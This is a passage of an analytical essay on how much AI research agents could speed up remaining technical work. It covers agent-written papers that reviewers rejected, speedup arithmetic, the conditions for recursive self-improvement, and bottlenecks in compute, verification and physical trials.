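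The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers gave their papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions much like those of the original researchers, then dropped their hypotheses after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half the money for model use unspent. AI reviewers warned them about many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised, but the agents added caveats to their papers and continued in the same direction.

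Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Repeating one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same weaknesses, so the choice of model was probably not their main cause. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models on more papers.

Claude Opus 4.8 outscored experienced researchers in Chen's study but failed badly in Kirgis's. The most likely reason is that Chen's agents received a score after every attempt, while Kirgis's had to decide for themselves what counted as a good answer. If so, agents will help most with the remaining problems whose solutions can be tested quickly and reliably.

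### When part of the work stays slow

Suppose AI makes 80 percent of the work on the remaining obstacles ten times faster and does nothing for the other 20 percent. The speed of the whole job rises by a factor of

1 / (0.2 + 0.8/10) = 1 / 0.28 ≈ 3.6

If AI did its 80 percent instantly, the overall speedup would still be only 1/0.2, or 5 times. A lag of 12 years would shrink to about 3.4 years in the first case and 2.4 in the second. That would be a large improvement, but solving the remaining problems would still take years after the milestone.

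Optimists can reply that the slow part may shrink too, as AI learns to do more of the work:

| Share of the work that becomes ten times faster | Speed of the whole job |
|---|---|
| 80% | 3.6 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times |

Even modest help with the slow part can speed up the whole job considerably. If AI made the slow 20 percent twice as fast, the whole job in the first example would go 5.6 times as fast. If AI instead made the other 80 percent a hundred times faster, the whole job would go only 4.8 times as fast. AI could help with slow experiments by predicting which ones will fail, so people run fewer of them. It might also find a way around an obstacle, as chip makers did when they put water under the lens.

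This reply is strongest if better AI also speeds up the work of improving AI. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculated how strong that feedback would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without any more people or computing power. Their condition is

return to research × gain in research effort per point × 6.5 > 1

The points are on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The 6.5 means that tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points. The return to research is the growth of algorithmic efficiency relative to the growth of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1 because they estimate that both have roughly tripled each year. Each additional point therefore has to raise research productivity by about 15 percent.

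Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each one-point rise in a model's score has recently raised engineers' speed by at most 9 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than a model from February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' speed. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain, which is about 9 percent per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's figure is very likely too high. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough but seems to be getting stronger.

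That conclusion is less certain than it looks, because the paper also cites an estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year when every stage of training is counted. This would roughly double the return to research and lower the threshold to about 7 percent, below the paper's 9 percent. But if AI has only doubled researchers' productivity, the gain is about 4 percent per point, below both thresholds. Nobody outside the companies has the data to settle this, and the paper lists what they would need to publish.

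Even if the feedback became strong enough, it could stall. If an AI system depends on two algorithms and AI can improve only one of them, the other will still need as much compute as before, however efficient the first becomes. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, because progress accelerates for a while and then slows until AI can improve the other algorithm too. They also consider it plausible that AI will speed up work that is easy to check, such as making algorithms more efficient, well before it improves at the messier jobs that matter to the rest of the economy.

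### Experiments, checking and physical trials

Adding researchers, human or artificial, can't speed up every part of AI research, because experiments need computing power and so do the AI agents themselves. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and the final training of its models used 10 percent. Studies have not established how much additional researchers could compensate for a shortage of chips. Local opposition can also limit the construction of data centers, and it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

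Somebody also has to check the results. If checking a piece of work takes a person a fifth as long as doing it, agents can make the work at most five times faster, however quickly they produce it. Formal proof checkers save much of this time in mathematics. Elsewhere, AI reviewers could take over some of the checking, since they found real faults in the papers that Kirgis's agents wrote. But for the hardest problems, the difficulty that Bowkis and colleagues describe would remain, because people would then have to know whether to trust the reviewers.

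Physical work is slower still. Livermore's 13-year schedule for a fusion plant allowed three years for development, seven for design and construction, and three for verification. If AI had made development ten times faster and changed nothing else, the total would have fallen to 10.3 years. Halving the time for design and construction as well would have brought it to 6.8 years, with verification taking nearly half of that. A regulator might accept a shorter trial if models improved, but AI can't shorten a test of how a chamber wall holds up over three years.

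### Whether earlier technologies are a fair comparison

Earlier technologies are a good guide to how long a problem will take when the work has to wait for construction, wear testing, patient trials or permission, because AIs doing the research would have to wait too. But they are much less informative about software problems with quick tests, where thousands of AI agents can try ideas day and night. Rosenblatt and Dostert had no such labor, and problems like theirs could now be solved much faster.

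Some earlier technologies helped to improve themselves. Engineers have used computers to design better computer chips for decades, but clock speeds still stopped rising rapidly at about 4 gigahertz. Cunningham and colleagues note that in industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research effort. Computer-aided chip design is probably the closest comparison available, and it gives little support to the idea that a technology will remove its own obstacles once it is good enough to help.

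But those computers only did calculations for people who had already decided what to try. A system that could also choose the problem, notice that an approach had failed and start again would be a new kind of labor, and we could learn much less about it from the older cases. Kirgis's agents could not do this reliably. If later agents write papers that such reviewers accept, that will be a better reason to set the older cases aside than any rise in the share of work companies give to AI.
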